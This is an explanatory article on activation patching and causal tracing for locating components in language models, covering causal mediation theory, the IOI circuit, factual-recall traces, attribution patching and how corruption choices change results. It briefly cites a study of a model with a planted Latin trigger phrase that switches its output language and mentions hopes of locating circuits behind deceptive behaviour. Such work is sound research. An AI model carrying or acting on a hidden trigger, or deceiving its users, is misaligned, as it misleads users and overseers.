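# Activation patching and causal tracing: locating model components, and the confounding problem

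## What activation patching is for, and the causal ideas behind it

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and records an activation, the numbers that one internal part computes. The researcher then runs the network on a different input, replaces the same part's activation with the recorded one, and measures how much the output changes. A large change suggests that the part carries information that distinguishes the two inputs and that the network uses this information. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow.

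Activation patching is used to locate the parts of a model that produce a particular behavior. For example, given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", a language model answers "Seattle", and researchers want to know which of its parts supplied the city. Complete access to the network does not settle this. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers in a sense already have all the low-level causal facts, since they can account for every output in terms of weights and activations. But nobody can read an explanation made of millions of numbers. A person can study a few dozen parts, if those are responsible for most of the model's behavior on a task.

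### The parts of a transformer

Language models of the kind discussed here are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and carries one such vector per token through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update for token i at layer l as

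h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h is the residual stream, a is what the attention heads add and m is what the MLP layer adds.

Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from them to the current token's residual stream. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one token at a time. It expands the token's vector into a larger set of intermediate values, called neurons, passes them through a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

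*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small head by head. The model has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers usually call whatever part they choose to patch a "component", whether it is a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or the residual stream at one layer and token. Each layer takes as input the sum of earlier layers' outputs, so a component in layer 3 can influence the model's output along many routes, some through components in layers 4 to 12.

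### From correlation to intervention

Suppose a neuron takes high values whenever the prompt mentions a nurse or a secretary and low values when it mentions a carpenter, and the model's preference for "she" over "he" rises and falls with it. The neuron still may not contribute to the preference. Perhaps no later layer uses it, and the two are correlated only because the profession in the prompt determines both.

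A common cause of this sort is called a confounder. It affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two can vary together even if neither produces the other. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treat a neural network as a causal graph, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. In that graph, the input is upstream of every activation and of the output, so it confounds the relationship between them. Correlations between activations and outputs are therefore easy to find but are weak evidence of which activations matter.

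The same weakness affects probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property, such as a part of speech, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present. Vig and colleagues object that it may be there by coincidence, without the model using it, and that it is hard to distinguish what the model has learned from what the classifier has learned. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, October 2026) calls this limitation the "causal gap".

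We can test whether an activation affects a model's output by intervening on it. An intervention sets a variable's value regardless of its normal causes. Geiger and colleagues define the simplest kind as replacing the function that computes the variable with a constant. For example, we can keep the prompt "The nurse said that", set a neuron to a new value, and see whether the predicted pronoun changes. The prompt can't explain a change in the output because it stays the same. In activation patching, the new value comes from a run on another prompt, so the choice of that prompt matters a good deal.

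### Mediators, direct effects and indirect effects

The vocabulary for causes that work through intermediate steps comes from statistics and epidemiology. Vig and colleagues introduce it with an example from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001). A drug acts on a disease but also gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Aspirin is a mediator, a variable on a path from the cause to the outcome. The drug's total effect is the whole difference it makes to the patients' health. The indirect effect is the part that runs through the aspirin, and the direct effect is the part that bypasses it.

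If sicker patients take more aspirin and also recover more slowly, severity of illness is a confounder. Simply comparing aspirin takers with everyone else will then make aspirin look harmful, even if it does nothing.

Direct and indirect effects can also work against each other. Pearl describes a birth-control pill that doctors suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy makes thrombosis more likely, so the pill raises the risk directly and lowers it indirectly. The total effect therefore varies with how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant, even though the pill's chemistry stays the same.

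To measure a direct effect one can hold the mediator fixed and vary the cause. No such recipe exists for the indirect effect: as Pearl notes, there is no variable to hold fixed that would shut off the direct route. His solution was to give the mediator the value that it would have had under the other treatment. Write x for treatment, x* for no treatment, Z for aspirin intake and Y for recovery, and let Z(x) be the amount of aspirin a patient takes when treated. Averaged over patients, the definitions are:

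- total effect = Y(x) − Y(x*)
- natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*)
- natural indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*)

In the experiment that the last line describes, the doctor withholds the drug from every patient but gives each one as much aspirin as that patient would have taken on the drug. Activation patching is the same experiment with a sentence in place of the patient, a change of wording in place of the drug, and an attention head in place of the aspirin.

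This is nearly impossible to do with people. Pearl credits the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland with pointing out that researchers would have to test the same group twice, treated and untreated. Researchers who work with patients therefore rely on assumptions. One, set out in *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), is that the treatment does not cause a confounder of the mediator and the outcome. Vig and colleagues stress that with a network they can compute the output for the same sentence under any intervention, so they can observe both sides of the comparison rather than infer them.

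In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In a nonlinear system they may not, as another of Pearl's examples shows. A patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works on him only when aspirin is present. With treatment, he recovers. If he gets the drug but his aspirin stays at its untreated level of zero, he does not recover, so the natural direct effect is zero. If he gets the aspirin without the drug, he again does not recover, assuming that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, so the natural indirect effect is also zero. His recovery depends entirely on the drug and the aspirin changing together, which is an interaction effect that neither separate measurement captures.

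### Neurons and heads as mediators of gender bias

Vig and colleagues applied these definitions to gender bias in language models, chiefly the GPT-2 family. Their worked example uses their simplest prompt, "The nurse said that", after which GPT-2 gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. They measure bias as the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one, which is about 0.14 here. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises "he" to 31.5% and lowers "she" to 2.4%, so the ratio rises to 13.1. They express the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

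They define a neuron as one coordinate of the vector that a layer produces for a token. To get a single neuron's indirect effect, they keep the sentence "The nurse said that", set the neuron at the profession word to the value it takes when that word is "man", and recompute the ratio. For the direct effect, they change "nurse" to "man" and hold the neuron at its "nurse" value. They built 2,873 examples from 17 templates and 169 professions.

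The experiments on attention heads used sentences containing a pronoun that could refer to either of two people, taken from two existing datasets, Winobias and Winogender. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer. The intervention changes "she" to "he". The mediator is the head's set of attention weights, which determine how much the head draws on each token. Most later patching work instead replaces the vector that the head outputs.

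The bias came from training. On the profession sentences, GPT-2 small has an average total effect of 112, compared with 0.12 for a copy with random weights. The bias was also concentrated in a few heads. On Winobias, patching 10 well-chosen heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching all 144 at once, and the first six of the ten are in layers 4 and 5. But Vig and colleagues also found that many heads reduce the effect, so ten heads can match the full set partly because some of the other 134 cancel one another.

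Patching about 4% of neurons was enough to match the effect of patching all of them. More than half of that 4% are in the embedding layer and the first hidden layer, as expected, since overwriting the early representation of "nurse" with that of "man" comes close to changing the word itself.

Patching components one at a time estimated their combined effect fairly well for heads but very poorly for neurons. For heads, the sum of the separate indirect effects differed from the effect of patching all heads together by between 0.7% and 11.3%, depending on the model. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0, while patching all of them together gave an effect of 112.3.

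Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that, for heads, the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect. They show that this follows if a head's indirect effect is about the same whether the rest of the network is processing "she" or "he", meaning there is little interaction. When they plotted the indirect effects in these two cases against each other, the fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an R² of 0.78. This is decent evidence of little interaction for these heads on this task, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it elsewhere. Transformer-XL and XLNet, which predict text from left to right as GPT-2 does, gave similar results for heads. In BERT, which fills in blanks, the effect looked concentrated under one way of scoring the continuations and spread out under another.

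### One technique, several names

The names reflect researchers' backgrounds. The direct effect is the oldest of the ideas. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined a "pure" direct effect in 1992, and Pearl adopted the definition in 2001 and called it "natural". The study of such effects is called causal mediation analysis, and Vig and colleagues kept that name when they applied it to language models.

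Geiger and colleagues use the term "interchange intervention" for an operation that fixes some variables of a causal model to the values they would have under a different input. They start from a different question, whether a simple, readable algorithm faithfully describes what a network does. In their framework, mediation analysis and patching are special cases of the same operation.

Meng and colleagues introduced the term "causal tracing" in 2022 for a version that adds random noise to the part of the prompt naming the subject, then restores clean activations one at a time. Wang and colleagues used the term "activation patching" in the same year. Van Duijn and colleagues treat the three terms as synonyms. It is more useful to keep "activation patching" for the general operation and "causal tracing" for the noise-based version, because adding noise causes its own problems.

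### Two tasks that recur in this literature

Meng and colleagues studied factual recall. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should answer "Seattle". They wanted to know which components retrieve the city, and at which token. They traced much of the effect to MLP layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name.

Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification (IOI), a task that depends more on grammar and less on knowledge. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the right continuation is "Mary". One can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored GPT-2 small by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of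 the wrong one. Across 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

They then worked backwards from the output and identified a circuit, a subset of the network that accounts for most of the behaviour. It consists of 26 heads in seven groups. In the order in which the information flows, taking the sentence above, these are:

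- Previous token heads: at the word after the first "John", they record that the word before it was "John".
- Duplicate token heads: at the second "John", they attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood.
- Induction heads: they supply the same signal by another route, attending from the second "John" to the word after the first and using what the previous token heads wrote there.
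- S-inhibition heads (S for subject): at the last word of the prompt, they pick up the signal from the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from that name.
- Name mover heads: at the last word of the prompt, they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
- Negative name mover heads: they write against the name they attend to and so lower the model's confidence in it.
- Backup name mover heads: they copy the right name to the output when a researcher has disabled the regular name movers.

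The circuit includes only attention heads, although Wang and colleagues report that the model can no longer do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are switched off. IOI has still become a standard test bed because it gives other researchers a detailed published answer to compare their own results with.

### What depends on getting it right

Researchers use localizations to decide where to intervene in a model. Meng and colleagues acted directly on their traces by editing weights in a middle MLP layer to make the model state a different fact. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a hope of finding the circuits behind deceptive behaviour and building safeguards on them. A wrong localization would lead researchers to edit or safeguard the wrong part of the network.

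Van Duijn and colleagues write in their textbook that activation patching allows "definitive causal claims", while probing and similar tools can only find correlations. Other work from 2026 disputes what the measured effect should be attributed to. Part of the textbook's claim is safe, because the network is deterministic and the prompt stays fixed. If the output changes when one activation is changed, the change in activation caused it.

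Concluding that the component is responsible for the behaviour when the model runs undisturbed requires a further inference, which can fail in several ways. The two prompts may differ in more than the property under study, so that the patch carries over other differences too. The effect may depend on what the rest of the network is doing, as the drug's effect depended on the aspirin. The patch may put the network into a state that it never reaches on its own. And a component that contributes to the behaviour may show no effect when patched, because another component does the same job.

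## Running the three forward passes

A forward pass is one run of a network from prompt to output. Activation patching uses three kinds: a clean run on the original prompt, a corrupted run on an altered prompt, and a patched run in which one component takes its activation from another run. Each pair of prompts needs one clean run, one corrupted run, and one patched run for every component tested.

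In the IOI task, for example, the clean prompt about John and Mary ends "John gave a book to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt is identical except that it ends "Mary gave a book to", which makes "John" correct. The metric, a single number that summarizes the output, can be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It should be positive in the clean run and negative in the corrupted run.

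### The procedure

Most experiments follow the outline that Heimersheim and Nanda give in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024):

1. Run the model on the clean prompt. Record the metric and store the activation of every component under test.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the metric. Both prompts need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.
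3. Run the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the stored clean value. Let the later layers recompute from what they now receive, and record the metric.
4. Remove the patch and repeat step 3 for the next component.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for more prompt pairs, and average each component's effect over them.
6. Draw the averages as a map, usually with tokens along one axis, layers along the other, and color showing the size of the effect.

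In step 3, the researcher changes one activation by hand, and the model computes the later activations that depend on it. Suppose the patch replaces the residual stream at the second name after layer 5. Layers 1 to 5 have already run on the corrupted prompt, so the patch doesn't affect them. From layer 6 on, the MLP layers at that token compute from the clean vector, and attention heads at later tokens can use it. Activations at earlier tokens don't change, because heads in these models attend only to the current and earlier tokens.

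A clean activation also carries the results of all the clean computation before it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Patching the neuron alone restores the answer, even though the head still receives corrupted input, because the neuron's stored value reflects what the head did in the clean run. So when patching a late component has a strong effect, earlier components may matter just as much.

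Some patches have a known correct result, so they can be used to check the code. Restoring the residual stream at the last token after the final layer must return exactly the clean prediction, since the model computes its prediction from that vector alone. Restoring every altered token before the first layer must do the same. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ran the second kind of check in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, using an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. Restoring all the phrase's tokens at the first layer recovered about 100% of the effect.

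### Denoising and noising

The steps above copy clean activations into a corrupted run. Researchers call this denoising, and it tests whether a component's clean activation is sufficient to restore the right answer. In noising, the researcher instead stores activations from the corrupted run, copies one of them into the clean run and checks whether the model still gives the right answer. This tests whether the clean activation is necessary. Despite the names, neither procedure requires random noise.

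Noising and denoising can give very different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with logic gates. Suppose a component C produces the right answer only when both A and B supply the right information (an AND gate). Denoising only A or only B doesn't restore the answer because the other is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks it. If C needs the right information from only one of them (an OR gate), denoising either one restores the answer, but noising only one doesn't break it because the other is still intact.

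Pearl's patient, who needs both the drug and the aspirin, is like the component that needs both A and B. Giving him only the aspirin corresponds to denoising and does nothing. Taking the aspirin away while he is on the drug corresponds to noising and prevents his recovery. A researcher who runs both directions and finds a large noising effect but a small denoising effect has reason to look for a partner component.

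### From three outputs to one number

Write M for the metric. For denoising, the definitions are:

- total effect = M(clean) − M(corrupted)
- indirect effect = M(patched) − M(corrupted)
- normalized recovery = indirect effect / total effect

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. The total effect is 4.0 − (−1.0) = 5.0. The indirect effect is 1.5 − (−1.0) = 2.5, and the normalized recovery is 2.5/5.0 = 0.5.

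Converted to odds, these numbers show that the model favors "Mary" over "John" by about 55 to 1 in the clean run and "John" over "Mary" by nearly 3 to 1 in the corrupted run. With the patch, it favors "Mary" by about 4.5 to 1, so a recovery of one half is enough here to flip the model's answer back to "Mary".

For noising, the indirect effect is M(clean) − M(patched). If noising the same component lowers the clean run's 4.0 only to 3.0, its effect is 1.0, or a fifth of the total. Both figures are correct, but they differ because the rest of the network was processing a different prompt in each case. A result therefore means little unless the researcher states the direction.

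Normalized recovery can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A negative value means the patch moved the output further from the clean answer, and a value above 1 means the patch overshot it. The recoveries of different components don't have to add up to 1.

Averaging recoveries across prompt pairs can be misleading, because the ratio becomes unstable when the total effect is small. For example, if two pairs have total effects of 5.0 and 0.1 and indirect effects of 2.5 and 0.3, their recoveries are 0.5 and 3, which average to 1.75. But the summed indirect effects are only 55% of the summed total effects. One can avoid this by discarding pairs on which the corruption hardly changes the output, or by averaging the effects before dividing.

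### Causal tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL

Causal tracing uses the same three passes, with noise in place of a second prompt. Meng and colleagues applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers.

For the clean runs, they collected 1,000 statements that the model completes correctly and cut each one off just before the answer. The model gave the correct next token an average probability of 27.0%. For the corrupted runs, they kept the words but added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which are the vectors that represent its tokens before the first layer. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves, and they repeated each run with ten different draws of it. The probability of the correct token fell to 8.47%. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Noise of only one standard deviation lowered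 the probability too little to leave much for a patch to restore. (The choice between noise and other corruptions matters for other reasons too.)

Each patched run restored one clean residual-stream vector, and together the runs covered every token and every layer. The effect was strong in two regions of the map. One was the "late site", at the last token of the prompt in the final layers. A strong effect is expected there because the model's answer is computed from that position. The unexpected finding was the "early site", in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. In a model that processes text from left to right, this is the first position at which the whole name is available.

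The effect at the early site peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15 (counting from 0), so restoring a single vector recovered a little under half of the total effect. The exact peak is uncertain, because an appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% for this layer, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points. The map also hides differences between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective layer at that token separately for each fact, the restored probability averaged 19.5%, a gain of 11 points. Picking the highest of many values inflates this figure somewhat, but the larger gain suggests that the best layer varies from fact to fact.

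The next experiments compared the MLP layers with the attention layers. Restoring the output of a single layer of either type did almost nothing, so the experiments restored ten consecutive layers at once. At the last subject token, the peak effect was 6.6 points for the MLP layers and 1.6 for the attention layers. Attention mattered more at the late site. The 6.6 and 1.6 points are not shares of the 8.7 points, because a residual-stream vector contains everything that the layers below have written, while the 6.6 points come from inserting ten MLP outputs into an otherwise corrupted run.

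A further experiment tested whether the effect at the early site depends on the MLP layers. Meng and colleagues recorded the MLP outputs at the last subject token in the corrupted run. They then restored the clean residual stream at some layer as before, but kept that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The clean vector could still influence the answer through attention, but it could no longer change the outputs of later MLP layers at that token.

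Under this restriction, restoring the lowest layers lost its effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention layers in the same way did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers. These results are consistent with the low layers holding a representation of the subject that the middle MLP layers must process before the residual stream contains what the later layers need.

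From these results, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" hypothesizes that the model recalls facts through its middle MLP layers, which take in a representation of the subject at the last token of its name and output properties associated with it. These outputs would accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in the higher layers would copy the result to the last token of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

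The traces only partly support this hypothesis. They show that information at the early site can restore the answer, and that MLP computation at that token contributes. They don't show that the weights of those layers store the facts, so Meng and colleagues also edited the weights.

### The two sites in other kinds of model

Similar traces appeared in the transformers GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although attention in the first layers played a larger role there. Mamba is a harder test because it has neither attention heads nor separate MLP layers and instead carries a running state from token to token. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced 400 facts through it, corrupting prompts by swapping the subject, for instance replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé in "Michael Jordan professionally played".

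The finding about tokens and depth carried over to Mamba, where both sites appeared again. But no part of Mamba acted only at the early site, as the MLP layers do in transformers, and the roles of its parts overlapped in a repeat of the freezing experiment.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied causal tracing to models that generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps. These models can use the words both before and after a token when processing it. The whole name is therefore available at every token, and there is no obvious reason for the last subject token to be special. Park and Jo still found the early site at that token in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, again mainly in MLP layers.

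LLaDA is better evidence than Dream because its developers trained it from scratch. Dream's developers started from the weights of an ordinary left-to-right model, so Dream may have inherited the pattern. The peaks were weaker and more spread out in both diffusion models than in comparable left-to-right models, even when Park and Jo compared only facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence.

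Mixture-of-experts models replace an MLP layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Patching the layer's output restores the outputs of all the selected experts at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one expert. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) first patched whole layers at the last token of the prompt, then single experts. They used 128 facts to choose the layer and the expert, and another 128 to measure the effects of patching them.

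In Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the router selects 8 of 128 experts, restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on average. One expert alone restored 0.46, about 0.4 more than other active experts in the same layer. In Mixtral, where the router selects 2 of 8, restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but the expert chosen for patching restored only 0.10, less than other active experts did. The two selected experts together restored more than other pairs. Patching the whole layer gave a clear positive result in both models, and only patching individual experts and pairs revealed the difference between them.

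### Estimating all the patches at once

Each patched run measures the effect of one component on one prompt pair. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so patching each one takes 144 runs per pair, and many more if the researcher patches each head at each token separately. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a causal trace over 1,000 ten-token prompts with ten draws of noise would take 4.8 million runs. Patching every neuron separately would take too many runs to be practical. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

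Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects together. Keep the corrupted prompt fixed and treat the metric as a function M(a) of one component's activation a, with the later layers recomputing as usual. Let a₀ be the activation in the corrupted run and δ the difference between the clean activation and a₀. Actual patching measures M(a₀ + δ) − M(a₀). A Taylor expansion gives

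M(a₀ + δ) = M(a₀) + ∇M(a₀) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

Here ∇M is the gradient, which specifies how fast the metric changes with each coordinate of the activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes along the way. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

estimated indirect effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · ∇M(a₀)

For example, an activation with two coordinates might be (0.2, 1.0) in the corrupted run and (0.8, 0.5) in the clean run, a difference of (0.6, −0.5). If the gradient is (3, −1), the estimate is 0.6 × 3 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 2.3, close to the true effect of 2.5 in the worked case above.

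The method uses two forward passes, one clean and one corrupted, to obtain the activations, and one backward pass, as used in training, to compute the gradient with respect to every activation at once. Each component then requires only one dot product. To estimate the effect of noising, take the gradient from the clean run instead and swap the two activations.

### Two causes of missed components

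The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at the rate it has at the starting point. Kramár and colleagues compared estimates with actual patches and found two situations in which an important component scores near zero. They used noising, so their gradients come from the clean run.

The first cause is saturated attention. A head computes its attention weights by comparing a vector at the current token, the query, with a vector at each available token, the key. The softmax function then turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1. When one token already has nearly all the weight, small changes in the query barely affect the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. Replacing the query entirely may still shift attention to other tokens.

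If a head splits its attention between two tokens and the first token's score is higher by 7, the first token's weight is 0.999. If the patch lowers the score difference by 10, the gradient estimate of the drop in that weight is about 0.01, while the actual drop is 0.95.

Kramár and colleagues fix the problem by computing this one step exactly. They calculate the attention weights that the patched query or key would produce, then multiply the change in those weights by the gradient with respect to them. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

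The second cause is cancellation. A component may raise the metric directly and lower it indirectly, through its influence on later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +5.0 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a true total of 0.5. If the estimate gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 5.0 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the correct value.

Kramár and colleagues break up such cancellations by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero. They then average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If the opposing effect runs through one layer, the pass that leaves out that layer will reveal the component. This requires as many backward passes as the model has layers. It helps less when the researcher averages over many prompt pairs, since a near-perfect cancellation on one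 pair is unlikely to recur on the next.

They call the version with both repairs AtP* and use it to decide which components to patch first. Actually patching the top-ranked components then shows which ones scored too high. It cannot reveal an important component that scored too low to make the list, so the two repairs target that error. They also patch random subsets of the remaining components together and use the results to bound how large a missed effect could be. In their tests on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the important components with less compute than any other search method they tried, and the repairs usually helped further.

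### How far to trust the estimate

Later work offers other replacements for the single gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes accumulating gradients at several points along the path between the two inputs when the gradient is near zero. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from a method that passes relevance scores backwards through the network. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests whether errors measured on a few actual patches can help correct the remaining estimates.

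Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the network after the patched component, so corrections made only at the component are not enough. Across three models, the curvature of the whole downstream computation was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and the two were nearly uncorrelated. They propose adding the second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, which they can compute without building the full matrix H. If this term is large relative to the first-order estimate, the estimate may be unreliable. They left AtP* out of their comparison because it works with different units, so their argument does not directly refute it.

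Attribution patching can underestimate a component's importance. One attention head from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by actual patching but only 27th by attribution patching, because the estimate was less than a quarter of the true effect. Adding the second-order term to the estimate moved the head up to 12th.

The gains depend heavily on the task. With Llama-3.1-8B on the IOI task, the average error for the five most important heads was 19.8% of the range of true effects. The second-order term reduced it to 8.4%, and applying the correction in five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5%. On factual recall, the same five steps reduced the error only from 53.2% to 48.7%. Researchers tracing facts in this model still have to patch the most important heads directly to measure their effects.

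Reliability also varies between models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, estimated each layer's effect and then patched a selection of layers to measure the actual effects. The estimates and actual effects had a correlation of 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5. When they reversed directions such as "left" and "right" in the instructions for π0.5, the estimates for several layers were close to zero or slightly positive, while patching gave strongly negative effects. Patching only the layers with the highest estimates could easily miss such a failure, so the check should include some low-ranked layers.

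## Choosing the corrupted prompt, the metric and the unit to patch

Two researchers can follow the same three-run procedure on the same model and task and still report different components, because the procedure leaves open how to alter the prompt, how to score the output and how much of the network to patch at once. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the main options on factual recall, the IOI task, arithmetic and two smaller tasks. They used only denoising, and their largest model, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters. Later studies give some idea of how well their advice holds in other settings.

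### Noise or a replacement word

The main alternative to the noise used in causal tracing is symmetric token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" becomes "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and the right answer changes from "Paris" to "Kyoto". Replacement takes more work than noise, which can be applied to any prompt without a partner prompt, but it gives the model an ordinary sentence with its own right answer.

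To compare noise and replacement on facts, Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of true statements from Meng and colleagues' data. In GPT-2 XL, they restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, close to the early site in the original traces. With replacement, the peak barely stood out, whether they scored the output by probability or by logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise than with replacement.

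Part of the gap may come from how much information each method removes. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji are both landmarks in cities, so swapping one for the other leaves a prompt that still indicates what kind of answer should follow. Noise can remove that information too, and restoring it then adds to the patch's measured effect. Similarly, Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people but misses those that respond the same way to any political leader.

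Noise does not always give the higher peak, though. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-J on addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers concentrated the effect up to 4 times more sharply than noise did. On multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. So scaling down an old noise-based result cannot correct it.

In the IOI task, they corrupted only the second "John", either with noise or by replacing it with "Mary". They patched each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. In the table, "9.9" means head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0. KL divergence measures how far apart two output distributions are.

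| Corruption of the second "John" | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
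| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

With the logit difference, the two corruptions give the same result for every head except the duplicate token head 3.0. With the other metrics, noise fails to detect the S-inhibition head 8.10 and the name mover 9.9. It also marks head 0.10 as harmful, although Wang and colleagues found that this head helps by signalling the repeated name. Even the longest list has only 8 of the 26 heads in their circuit. This is partly because a few very large effects raise the standard deviation, and with it the threshold, so a head with a moderate effect can be left off the list.

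Results on the two smaller tasks were similar. In one, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. Replacing "45" with "01" identified heads that earlier circuit studies had also found. Using noise instead missed one of those, head 8.11, under every metric and added heads that the earlier work had not reported. In Zhang and Nanda's results for the logit difference, three of the five helpful heads are the same under both corruptions, although they describe the two sets of heads as mostly disjoint. In the other task, a four-layer model fills in the documentation of a Python function. Noise again gave a longer and messier list, but every combination of corruption and metric detected the two heads that move the answer to the last token. Very large effects seem more likely than moderate ones to be detected even when the method is poorly chosen.

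### Evidence that noise disturbs other mechanisms

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove information about the corrupted word. Such noisy embeddings don't occur in training, so the layers that process them may respond in unusual ways. Head 0.10 is a likely example. It is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly. On clean prompts, it attends from the second "John" to the first, but under noise this attention largely disappears.

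They then measured the attention of the name mover heads, which copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When "Mary" replaced the second "John", their attention to the two names swapped. With noise, the heads put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other.

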